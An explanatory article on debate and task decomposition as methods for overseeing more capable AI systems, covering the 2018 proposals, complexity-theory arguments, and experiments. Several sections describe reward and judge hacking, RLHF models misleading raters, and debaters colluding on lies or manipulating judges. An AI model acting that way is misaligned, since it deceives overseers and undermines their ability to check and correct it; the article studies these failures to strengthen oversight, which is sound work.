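# Debate and task decomposition for overseeing stronger AI systems: the proposals, the implementations and the evidence

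## What problem are debate and task decomposition meant to solve?

Debate and task decomposition, both proposed in 2018, are methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not check alone. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. In task decomposition, people and models break a hard question into easier ones and combine the results into an answer. Both are kinds of *scalable oversight*, the usual name for methods meant to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest checking a very large number of outputs.

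### Training on approval

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, something gives the answer a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For a maths problem with a known final answer, or a program with tests to pass, an automatic checker can supply the score. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) credits such rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning. Open-ended questions and most of what people mean by safe behaviour have no such checker, so developers use approval as the reward instead.

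The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the main model then trains to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater short of time thinks it is, and what the reward model predicts. Training acts on the last. A newer variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), skips the human ratings and takes its reward from a language model acting as judge.

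A model can raise its score by getting better at the task or by drifting towards answers that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. The second is called *reward hacking*. When the scorer is a judge, a more exact term is *judge hacking*, which means winning approval through the judge's errors. A model can do this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces a wrong answer that the judge accepted as much as a right one.

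In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a model in training was asked how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly found 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, a larger model, accepted this answer. Wang trained two small models against a range of judges, in twelve pairings. Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang logged it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and in the worst pairing it fell from 33% to 2%. The short training partly explains why accuracy improved so little. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger of the two trained models gained about 5 points, but the smaller one still showed no detectable gain.

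The arithmetic behind this is simple, and Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, sets it out. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{approval} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

and approval overstates accuracy by

$$\text{approval} - a = (1-a)f - am.$$

If $a$ doesn't change, training for approval can raise the approval rate only by raising $f$ or lowering $m$. The overstatement can never exceed $1-a$, so a model has more room to hack its judge when it is wrong more often. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. That accuracy is artificially low because Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to create room for error. With the reasoning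 left in, the overstatement was only about 9 to 13 points. The result without reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how today's models behave on school maths, but it is more informative about tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where people most need oversight.

The same pattern appears in stronger models without that handicap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a baseline on competition-style maths, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The baseline's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The researchers could detect the peak because they had withheld the correct answers from training and used them to measure accuracy, but on a task without known answers, nobody would know when to stop training.

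Zhou tried a panel of three models from different developers that had to agree unanimously, and it still accepted 55% of the hacked wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. But such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so the protection depends on its ability to solve the problem, and there is no guarantee when it cannot.

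It is less clear how far ordinary RLHF teaches models to fool *people*. Wen and colleagues gave human evaluators 3 to 10 minutes per answer and found that the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after the model had been through RLHF, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found that the training pipeline had cut the stories so short that some 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story at all, so it could only reward how an argument sounded. In the one setting Chandna and colleagues retested, with a newer model and the full stories, the hacking disappeared and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They accept that optimising for human feedback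 creates an incentive to mislead, but they did not repeat the human ratings, so the size of the effect on human raters remains an open question.

### A report nobody has time to check

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed debate, mentions a request for a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to lower interest rates. AI systems now routinely write long research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a report may contain hundreds of claims and that verifying just one can take hours. At an hour each, checking three hundred claims would take more than seven working weeks.

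Expertise helps less than one would expect. Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check reports on questions the specialists had posed in their own fields. Some of the claims were hidden tests whose correctness was already known. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so the specialists missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors, even if they misjudged every sound claim. Jain and colleagues gave an easier task to paid raters without special training, who could use the web to judge single sentences from ordinary AI responses. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time.

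Many readers do not check references thoroughly. In a small survey of 30 peer reviewers for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% said they do not. This matters more when the references are unreliable. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports could not be confirmed from the pages they cited. One report stated that the UK competition authority had closed its investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November.

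If the readers' approval is the training signal, a model gets as much reward for a false date with a respectable link beside it as for a true one, and it may well get more for a confident conclusion than for an honest "the studies disagree". In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024), who has run several of the debate experiments, uses much the same example, in which people who do not understand the science in a report, or its implications, cannot give feedback that improves the report.

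### Checking a piece instead of the whole

One click exposes the date in the Amazon example, so a reader who could never check the whole report could settle that claim in a minute if someone pointed it out. Both proposals rely on this difference between checking a whole report and checking a single claim. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to point out such claims. Decomposition divides the work until every piece is small enough for someone to handle. Its best-known form, *iterated amplification*, builds a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions.

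Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how difficult they are for people. People can do some tasks themselves, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are ones people cannot do but can recognise when done well, and a model can learn these from people's approval. These two kinds of task are analogous to the complexity classes P and NP, roughly the problems a computer can solve quickly and those whose solutions it can check quickly. For example, finding the factors of a large number is slow with known methods on ordinary computers, but multiplying them to check the answer is quick. In harder tasks still, people cannot recognise a good answer without help, because the flaw is too subtle to notice or the behaviour too strange to follow.

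The board game Go illustrates how help might work at that level. When AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human strength, proposes a move, a novice cannot tell whether it is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two play the game to the end, the novice can count the score to see who won.

Some evidence suggests that people judge better when they are given a specific dispute rather than a bare claim. When Huang and colleagues had specialists rule on objections that AI agents raised with evidence, instead of judging claims from scratch, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds. The agents also improved between rounds and the specialists looked more than once, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the format.

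Go is an easier case, though, because its rules determine who has won at the end of the game. Research reports have no equivalent. Huang and colleagues point out that many claims in such reports have no citation because they combine information from several documents, and that a claim can match its source exactly even when the source is outdated or disputed. Checking a single source can't refute claims like these. Both proposals require that the small checks together settle the large question, and that the judge sees the piece that matters.

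### Testing oversight before it is needed

An oversight method can't be evaluated on answers that nobody can check. Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this in 2021, called *sandwiching*, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental design. The model's ability at the task falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts use the oversight method under test to try to get reliable work out of the model, without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts only grade the results at the end.

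Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a lot of debunked research and social media chatter. Non-clinicians would try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, and would keep adjusting it until they were satisfied (the inner loop). Clinicians would then compare the result with a model that clinicians had supervised themselves. If it fell short, the researchers would revise the oversight method and start again (the outer loop). The aim is a method that works on the first attempt without grading, since no expert will be able to grade systems that surpass all experts.

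The 2022 experiment relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and known answers to multiple-choice questions replaced the experts. People using a chatbot they knew to be unreliable scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The study was small, with 100 questions per task and four participants counted on each. The researchers had excluded one more participant from each group for outscoring the model unaided, because the design requires non-experts to perform worse than the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied the design to people who cannot write or check code themselves but direct a model that writes software for them.

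Michael argues that such results count as evidence because a method that lifts non-experts to expert level might also lift experts above expert level. This is an extrapolation, and the distance from expert to superhuman may not resemble the distance from layman to expert. Sandwiching also stops working once models overtake the experts on a task, because the experts can no longer grade the results. Researchers then need tasks whose answers can be established in some other way, which is one reason so many of the experiments use mathematics.

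### The terms of the experiments

In a typical experiment, researchers give a judge some form of help with questions whose answers the researchers already know, then measure how often the judge is right. This percentage is called *judge accuracy*, so a judge who rules correctly on 80 of 100 questions scores 80%. To show that the help is useful, researchers need a baseline to compare the score with.

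In *direct answering*, the simplest comparison, the judge chooses an answer with no help. In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for an answer with no opponent, and the judge can question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF and assigned the consultant the wrong side half the time. With two possible answers, a judge who always believes the consultant then scores 50%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, and they added an "open" version in which the consultant picks its own side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a similar position to a consultancy judge, although the chatbot has not been assigned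 the wrong side half the time.

Experiments also differ in what puts the judge at a disadvantage. Under an *information gap*, the debaters can read evidence that the judge cannot. For example, they have a 5,000-word story, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Under a *capability gap*, the judge sees everything but knows less or reasons less well, as when a weak model and a strong one read the same maths problem. An information gap is easy to create by hiding the story. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) argue that future systems will probably differ from people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what they have read, so a capability gap is closer to the real problem, though harder to establish. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures the judges' accuracy before they read any debate, to show whether they already knew the answer.

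In some debates one side, the *proposer*, gives an answer and the other, the *critic*, argues that it is wrong. *Proposer accuracy* is how often the proposer's answer is right, whatever the judge decides. A proposer who solves 75 problems out of 100 scores 75%, even if the judge approved 90 of the solutions. Proposer accuracy can differ from judge accuracy, but a judge who approves every answer from a proposer who is right 95% of the time is also 95% accurate, despite doing nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. For this reason the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues tracks its judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and by convention is zero for a judge who approves everything. Judge accuracy matters most to somebody who has to accept or reject an answer today, while proposer accuracy matters most for training better systems.

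Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to learn through *self-play*, in which a model trains by competing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did to learn Go. Self-play takes a lot of compute. *Best-of-N* sampling is a substitute that takes less. It draws several arguments from a model, for example sixteen, and keeps the one that another model scores as most persuasive, but it does not train the debater. According to the 2024 paper, the theoretical guarantees for debate cover only debaters whose training against the judge has converged, so experiments with best-of-N or untrained debaters test the proposal indirectly.

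## What did the 2018 debate proposal ask for?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI published their proposal in May 2018, when no language model could debate. They therefore described a game, gave a mathematical argument for it and tested a small version that used pictures instead of words.

### The game

Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is the one who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither can benefit by helping the other.

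Alice and Bob can be two copies of the same model, which trains by self-play. The verdicts supply the reward, and as one copy gets better at finding flaws in arguments, the other has to produce arguments with fewer flaws. People can't judge every debate the training needs, so a reward model trained on their verdicts judges most of them, as in RLHF. Irving and colleagues argue that the reward model can be less capable than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

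The purpose of debate is to train a model that can then answer questions without an opponent or a judge. The hope is that it has learned to give answers that would survive a challenge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead proposes keeping the opponent after training, without a human judge, and trusting an answer as long as the opponent doesn't point out a flaw.

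Debaters also choose their own answers, and both may give the same one, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues chose this rule partly to avoid training a model to deceive, and partly because nobody knows beforehand which answer to a hard question is false.

The proposal's main example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate has now narrowed from every possible destination to how long a passport takes, which the judge can look up. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is a poor signal to stop, since Bali may have seemed the obvious choice before anyone mentioned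 passports.

Each reply in this exchange attacks one weakness in what the other side has just said, rather than listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. A debater who changes course loses. If Alice had answered "wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should have won, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska. A debater can also win by refuting one of an opponent's points, however many others the opponent made. This rule keeps debates short, but Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find it unnatural. A judge who found one of Bob's points moving may still believe him after Alice shows that another was misleading.

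### A thousand claims and one check

Suppose a proposer claims that the conclusion of a long report is true because ten sub-claims are true. Each sub-claim rests on ten smaller claims, and each of those rests on ten more, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 leaf claims at the bottom. A judge who needs a minute for each would take almost 17 hours to check them all.

In a debate, the critic chooses one of the ten sub-claims and says it is false. The proposer defends it with the ten claims beneath it. The critic chooses one of those, and then one of the ten leaf claims beneath that. After these three choices, the judge has to check only one leaf claim, which takes a minute.

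If the conclusion is false but would follow from the ten sub-claims together, at least one sub-claim must be false, and the critic picks that one. The same reasoning applies at each level below, so the critic can always reach a false leaf claim, wherever the proposer hides the falsehood, and the proposer loses. A proposer whose claims are all true wins, because every path leads to a leaf claim that passes the check. If both sides play well, the proposer's best strategy is therefore to tell the truth.

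The sub-claims must together support the claim above them. A dishonest debater could offer ten true statements that don't support the conclusion, and the critic would then have to attack the inference instead. So the judge must assess some reasoning along the way, as well as check the final fact.

The argument also depends on the critic being able to find the false branch. If only one of the thousand leaf claims is false, a critic who guesses will reach it once in a thousand debates, which is no better than a random spot check. A critic who picks the right branch nine times in ten at each level will reach it in 73% of debates with three levels, but in only 35% with ten. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the false step.

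### How far could this go?

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to estimate how difficult a question could be and still be settled by debate. A program runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For an input of length 100, a program that takes the square of the length needs 10,000 steps. An exponential-time program might need $2^{100}$ steps, too many for any computer to finish in practice. The judge in the analogy is a polynomial-time program, which represents a person with limited time.

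*NP* consists of the yes-or-no questions for which a polynomial-time program can confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence. One example is whether any of the numbers −9, −4, 1, 3 and 14 add up to zero. The numbers −4, 1 and 3 do, which is easy to check. With a hundred numbers there are about $2^{100}$ groups to try, but checking one proposed group is still easy. A single AI system can settle questions of this kind by giving its judge an answer along with evidence.

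Now suppose the system answers that no group adds up to zero. Nobody knows a general way to show this briefly, but an opponent could refute it by naming one group that does. If the opponent names none, the judge can believe the claim, provided the opponent is good enough at searching that it would certainly have found such a group. The opponent's failure to object then gives the judge evidence it could not have gathered alone.

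Longer debates extend this further. Write $H$ for the judge, $q$ for the question and $x_0, x_1, \ldots$ for the debaters' statements. Alice wins a debate of $n$ statements under perfect play exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1,$$

which reads: there is an opening statement by Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, there is a further statement by Alice, and so on, after which the judge finds for Alice. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, such debates can settle every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that it is much larger, although nobody has proved it.

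The reason lies in a game with logical formulas. Lecture notes from Boston University give the example

$$\exists x_1\, \forall y_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall y_2\; (x_1 \wedge y_1) \vee (x_2 \wedge y_2),$$

where every letter is either true or false. The first player sets the $x$'s and wants the part in brackets, "$x_1$ and $y_1$, or $x_2$ and $y_2$", to come out true. The second sets the $y$'s and wants it to come out false. The whole formula is true exactly when the first player can always win. Here the second player wins by making both $y$'s false, so the formula is false. Trying every combination takes $2^{100}$ attempts when there are a hundred letters, but a referee watching two perfect players only has to put in the hundred values they chose and see who won. Any PSPACE question can be translated into a formula of this type without becoming much longer. A debate between perfect players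 therefore answers the question, and the judge's work stays small.

A more natural example from the paper is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. If Alice claims there are 169, she then has to say how many are below 500. If she gives the true number, 95, her total implies 74 in the upper half, which is one too many. If she says 96, her count for the lower half is wrong. Bob points to the half with the wrong count, Alice has to split it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that one number is prime.

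This example also shows how much "optimal play" assumes. For primes of up to 200 digits, the judge would have to follow about 660 rounds, which is tedious but possible. Alice and Bob would need to know the counts, which would take around $10^{100}$ steps to find with the best method the paper cites. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge has limited time but makes no errors. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, in principle, a weak judge's feedback need not limit what a model can learn to answer.

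Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it a serious limitation that an honest debater may need exponentially many steps to defend a true answer. A theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power also doesn't show whether a liar has the advantage when both sides have ordinary computers.

Even perfect play doesn't guarantee that the judge reaches the truth if the debate is too short or its rules are too narrow. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simplified debate in which the debaters may only reveal single facts, which are always true, to a judge who draws the correct conclusion from them. The judge reaches the truth if the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, because the honest debater can then reveal all of them alone. With fewer turns, the judge may not reach the truth. Suppose the question is whether an even number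 of twenty switches are on, and each switch is as likely to be on as off. If each debater has fifteen turns, a dishonest one can stall by revealing irrelevant facts. The judge will then have seen only fifteen switches, and an even number will still be as likely as an odd one. This doesn't happen in the prime-counting debate, because Alice has to commit to claims about whole ranges of numbers and Bob can challenge any of them.

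### A judge who sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters had access to the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, received only a few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. The researchers had already trained the judge to recognise digits from four or six pixels chosen at random from the pen strokes. It classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six such pixels and 48.2% with four.

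One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They declared their digits and then took turns revealing one stroke pixel each. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The judge picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The liar tried all nine wrong digits for each image, and the researchers counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of the nine won. In a second version, the liar did not have to declare a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

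| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar does not declare a digit | Debate, liar declares a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Pixels chosen half by an honest debater and half by a liar were far more useful to the judge than random ones. Making the liar commit to one digit helped the honest debater a great deal, especially with four pixels. Moving second also helped. In six-pixel debates with declared digits, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. In most of the successful lies, the liar claimed that the digit was an eight or a nine. This was probably because the debaters could not reveal background pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a gap where an eight would have had ink.

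But the experiment left most of the proposal untested. The debaters weren't trained. They chose pixels with a search program that tried thousands of continuations for each move and could use the judge to evaluate each one. This approximates perfect play, but it can't show whether self-play training would reach that level. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the results suggest that honesty is usually the better strategy in this game, but not that a model free to choose would learn this. The judge was at a disadvantage because it had less information than the debaters, rather than less ability. The debaters also only revealed pixels and never broke a claim down into smaller claims, which is the step that gives debate its power in the PSPACE argument.

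The comparison also favored debate, because random pixels are a weak baseline and the experiment had no consultancy condition, in which one debater picks all the pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 reworking, adds that condition and judges trained on the debates themselves.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version of debate in words. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. They may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. For example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues reported no formal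 results, but in their informal games at OpenAI the honest player tended to win, and they usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask questions to give the liar a fair chance.

### What could go wrong

The proposal depends on the paper's central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. The proposal also requires evenly matched debaters, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using two copies of the same model makes the debaters evenly matched, but it doesn't guarantee that either copy can find the flaw in the other's argument.

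Many of the worries the paper lists concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may need to rebut it with a premise that both debaters know is true but the judge does not accept. The paper suggests majority votes, training judges and selecting people who are good at judging, but does not test any of these.

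Judges may also fail to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow the dispute to one inference of the form "every A is a B, and every B is a C, so every A is a C", which the judge can check without knowing what the letters stand for. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and wondered whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

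Some questions are hard to narrow to a single point. A conclusion may rest on many weak pieces of evidence. One debater can summarise them and the other can challenge any part of the summary. This works if the pieces simply add up, but it is less clear whether it works when they interact. Claims about random events raise a related problem. If Alice claims that a fair coin came up heads a hundred times in a row, each flip is plausible by itself, so a debate that narrows to one flip won't expose the lie. Bob could point to the pattern here, but Irving and colleagues doubted that an honest debater would always have something so obvious to point to, and they left the problem open.

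Sometimes the right answer is "I don't know". The judge should reward a debater who says so and can defend it, but if ignorance is too easy to defend, debaters will claim it on every question. Researchers would notice a model that never commits to an answer, but they might not notice one that answers when it should have admitted ignorance, if its opponent is too weak to point this out.

Training may not reach the strategies that the theory describes. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate concern play at a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own, but no known theory shows that self-play must reach one. They describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and, with no lies to spot, lose the habit of spotting them, so that one can start lying again and win easily. Even near an equilibrium, a losing debater has a reason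 to gamble, as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight, and a misleading argument may be its best gamble.

Rewarding a powerful system for being convincing might also train it to manipulate people. Irving and colleagues relied on the opposing debater, Bob, to expose any manipulation. They kept the debate adversarial because nobody can measure honesty directly, so two debaters who were rewarded whenever they both seemed honest could agree on a consistent lie and share the reward. They also wanted statements to be short, because they thought a single sentence was unlikely to take control of a judge.

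Finally, training models to debate takes more resources than training a model to answer directly, and the model may use some of its capacity for arguing instead of answering. If this makes the system weaker or more expensive, developers may choose a less safe method. Irving and colleagues hoped that learning to anticipate objections would make models reason better, which would partly offset these disadvantages. They did not expect debate to keep a model reliable on inputs unlike its training data or on inputs designed to fool it, and said that both problems would need other methods.

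## What did the task-decomposition proposals ask for?

In a debate, the critic chooses which part of an answer the judge should examine, whereas in *iterated amplification* a person divides up the question and copies of an AI model answer the parts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the method and tested it on puzzles. The paper came out five months after the debate proposal, but the idea is older, since Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

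### The loop

Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a public transport system. A model could learn to imitate people's opinions of such designs, but those opinions may be poor. It could also learn from how real systems turned out, but each new result takes about ten years. Iterated amplification instead builds the training signal from answers to easier questions.

1. A person splits the question. Which design would be more useful? Which would cost less? What could go wrong with each?
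2. Copies of the current model answer these subquestions.
3. The person combines the answers into a verdict on the two designs. This takes value judgements, such as how much risk to accept for a lower price.
4. The model trains to give that verdict directly, in a single step, when it sees only the original question.
5. The improved model then answers the subquestions of harder questions, and the loop repeats.

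Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification and step 4 is the distillation. If $H$ is the person and $X$ the model, Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the two working together, and each round of training aims at

$$X_{\text{new}} \approx \text{Amplify}^H(X_{\text{old}}).$$

At the start, the model $X$ answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone and can settle only the simplest questions. The model learns to copy those answers. Once it gets simple questions right, it can help the person answer slightly harder ones, and it then learns those answers too. This works even if the help is inefficient. If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the model can still learn from their answers.

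Iterated amplification resembles the way AlphaZero learned Go. AlphaZero searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its network would have picked without searching, then trained the network to pick those moves directly. But iterated amplification has no outside score like the result of a Go game, which is determined by the rules. The only standard for a good answer is the way the person splits questions and combines the results, so nothing in the training process corrects a person who does this badly.

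Nobody could do this by hand for every training question, so a second model learns to split questions and combine answers as the person does, and it produces most of the training data. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement of the paper, lists two things the person must be able to do. The first is to break a task into clear smaller parts. For example, the task of defending a computer network could be split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The second is to do very small pieces of the task unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

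After training, the model answers in one call and may use a completely different method from the person's. Christiano and colleagues wanted to allow this because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much slower than considering it as a whole. It also means that people can't check the finished model's answer by reading the steps used to train it.

### Five puzzles and no people

The experiments used five kinds of puzzle with exact answers. In one of them, the model sees a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and has to say where a given item ends up after, for example, 40 shuffles. Looking up a single shuffle is easy. To find the position after 40, one can ask for the position after 20, and then ask where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. If $\sigma$ is the shuffle and $x$ the starting position,

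$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)).$$

In the proposal, a person does the splitting and combining. Christiano and colleagues had a hand-written program do all of it instead, and counted how often they had to consult the program.

| Puzzle | What the model had to find | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | An item's position after repeated shuffles | 7,000 |
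| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label on the tree that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all the values that match a pattern | 10,000 |

A comparison model learned from correct answers in the ordinary way, which took tens of millions of examples. The model trained by amplification learned to solve all five puzzles without seeing the correct answers, except for the single facts it could look up. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But it needed less expert work, because the splitting program supplied only thousands of demonstrations and the models generated the rest of the data.

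These results show that the loop can be stable when nobody supplies the answers, but not that people can split real questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the experiments don't show whether a model could learn the messy splits that real questions would need. OpenAI's announcement says people were left out because they would have complicated a first test. The model also has to practise on every kind of subquestion that might come up. For the puzzles, the researchers could simply generate these, but for transport planning, someone would have to work out what kinds there are.

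### Help with marking

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, proposed a related method called *recursive reward modelling*. People first train an assistant with a reward model, as in RLHF, on a task they can evaluate. The assistant then helps them evaluate a second, more capable model, which helps them evaluate a third.

One of the paper's examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Giving feedback on each attempt would mean reading a whole book, so people first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can tell whether an assistant has done them well. People then use the assistants' reports to score each novel.

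Leike and colleagues describe this as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. The novel-writing agent learns by trying things and keeping what scores well, instead of copying an answer that the person and the assistants have put together. It could therefore end up writing better than any of them, but it could also find bad novels that the assistants rate highly.

For this reason the evaluation has to be exhaustive. If it leaves out some aspect of the novel, training can push that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a list of things to check and another point out what the list omits, which is close to a small debate.

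The proposals also assume that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They acknowledge that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as working it out. They therefore ask for an explanation as well, which is usually easier to assess than to write. This helps only if a bad explanation is also easy to recognise.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants lead to larger ones in the models they help to train, and the same question arises for amplification. Suppose each answer depends on two answers from the level below and is wrong if either of them is wrong, and training adds a new error to 1% of answers. If nothing catches the errors, only about 53% of answers are right after six levels ($0.99^{63} \approx 0.53$). In the puzzle experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. But the splitting program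 could return a question mark when the subanswers contradicted each other, and contradictions are easier to spot in a puzzle than in a report on transport.

### A person with endless copies

*HCH*, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for what amplification would produce if training were perfect and the splitting never had to stop. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), a summary that Christiano endorsed as reasonable, explains it with a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Zhu pictures this as an infinite tree of people in boxes who pass questions down and get answers back instantly.

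Nobody could build this tree, but it describes the goal of the training, which is roughly the answer Hugh would reach if he could think about the question for as long as he liked. Zhu warns against assuming that a trained model contains such a tree. The model only learns to give answers, and the nearest thing to the tree is the group of copies that works on a question during amplification.

In weak HCH, the copies of Hugh can only ask and answer questions, while in strong HCH they can also talk to each other directly and share a memory. The difference matters if, for example, Hugh is asked how to build a rocket but doesn't know calculus. Zhu thinks weak HCH would struggle because no copy keeps what the others have learned. In strong HCH, the copies could build up the missing knowledge in the shared memory, although Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail.

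Both versions rely on the *factored cognition* hypothesis, which holds that expert reasoning can be split into small steps among people who each see very little of the whole. Ought (2018), a non-profit whose main project at the time was studying this hypothesis, described a way to test it using only people. Each participant gets one question and perhaps 15 minutes. They can take notes, reply, or pass subquestions to other participants, who know nothing about the problem beyond what the subquestion contains. If the question concerns a whole book, participants receive a reference to it and open the parts they need.

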